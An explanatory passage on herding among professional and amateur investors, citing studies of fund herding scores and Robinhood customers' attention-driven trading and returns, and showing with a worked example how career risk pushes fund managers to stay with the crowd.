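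Professionals herd only a little on average. Lakonishok and colleagues found an average herding score of 0.027 for US pension funds in the late 1980s. If half of all trades were purchases, that score would mean that about 53 of every 100 funds trading a typical share were on one side and 47 on the other. Wermers found an average of 0.034 for mutual funds between 1975 and 1994. He found higher scores for shares in small companies and among funds that invest in fast-growing companies.

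Amateurs' trades seem to move together more than professionals' do. In *Systematic Noise*, Barber, Odean and Zhu examined the trades of more than 700,000 individual investors at two US brokers. They found that the trades were highly correlated and that individuals were likely to keep buying the same shares from one month to the next. They tended to buy shares that had recently done well or had unusually heavy trading. Few of these investors can have known each other, so they were probably noticing the same companies and reacting in similar ways.

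*Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, by Barber, Huang and colleagues, found that Robinhood's customers concentrated on attention-grabbing shares even more than other amateurs did. Ten companies accounted for 35% of their net buying, compared with 24% for retail investors in general. When the app had outages, trading fell most in the shares attracting the most attention, which suggests that Robinhood's customers had been an important part of that trading. The researchers attribute some of the difference to inexperience and some to the app's design.

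Barber, Huang and colleagues found that the shares Robinhood's customers bought most intensely each day did 4.7% worse than expected over the next 20 trading days. Welch found that the same customers did well. The two results are compatible because Welch studied everything the customers owned, including large, familiar companies that most of them kept, rather than just the shares they were suddenly rushing to buy.

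Professional herds have a better record. Wermers found that shares mutual funds bought as a herd beat those they sold as a herd by 4% over the following six months. The funds may have been responding to the same good information, in which case herding moved prices to the right level sooner. The comparison with Robinhood is loose, because Wermers studied all herding over 20 years, while the Robinhood study covered only extreme bursts of herding over about two years.

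When amateurs suddenly crowd into a single share, their buying therefore looks like a contrarian indicator over about a month, as it did for GameStop in January 2021.

### Why a professional might stay with the crowd

Fund managers can lose clients or their jobs if they do worse than other managers. This career risk gives them a reason to herd that amateurs lack. John Maynard Keynes described it in 1936, writing that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

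Suppose a manager believes there is a 60% chance that shares will fall 20% over the next year and a 40% chance that they will rise 20%. The expected return is −4%, so selling would be better for the clients. But if the manager sells and prices rise, the fund will trail every competitor, and the manager might have a 50% chance of being fired. If the manager stays invested and prices fall, everyone else will have lost money too, and the chance of being fired might be only 5%.

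chance of losing the job after selling = 40% × 50% = 20%

chance of losing the job after holding = 60% × 5% = 3%

The manager is nearly seven times as likely to lose the job by doing what is best for the clients.

Career risk would help explain why fund managers who called AI shares a bubble in October 2025 held so little cash. Julian Robertson's experience in 1999 shows that this risk is real. Kelley and Tetlock list freedom from such pressure as one of amateurs' advantages over institutions.

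Fear for their careers cannot be the only reason professionals stay in bubbles too long. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found that young managers, who should fear for their careers the most, usually hold more conventional portfolios, but in the technology boom they moved further from their competitors. Securitisation managers misjudged the housing market even when dealing with their own homes.
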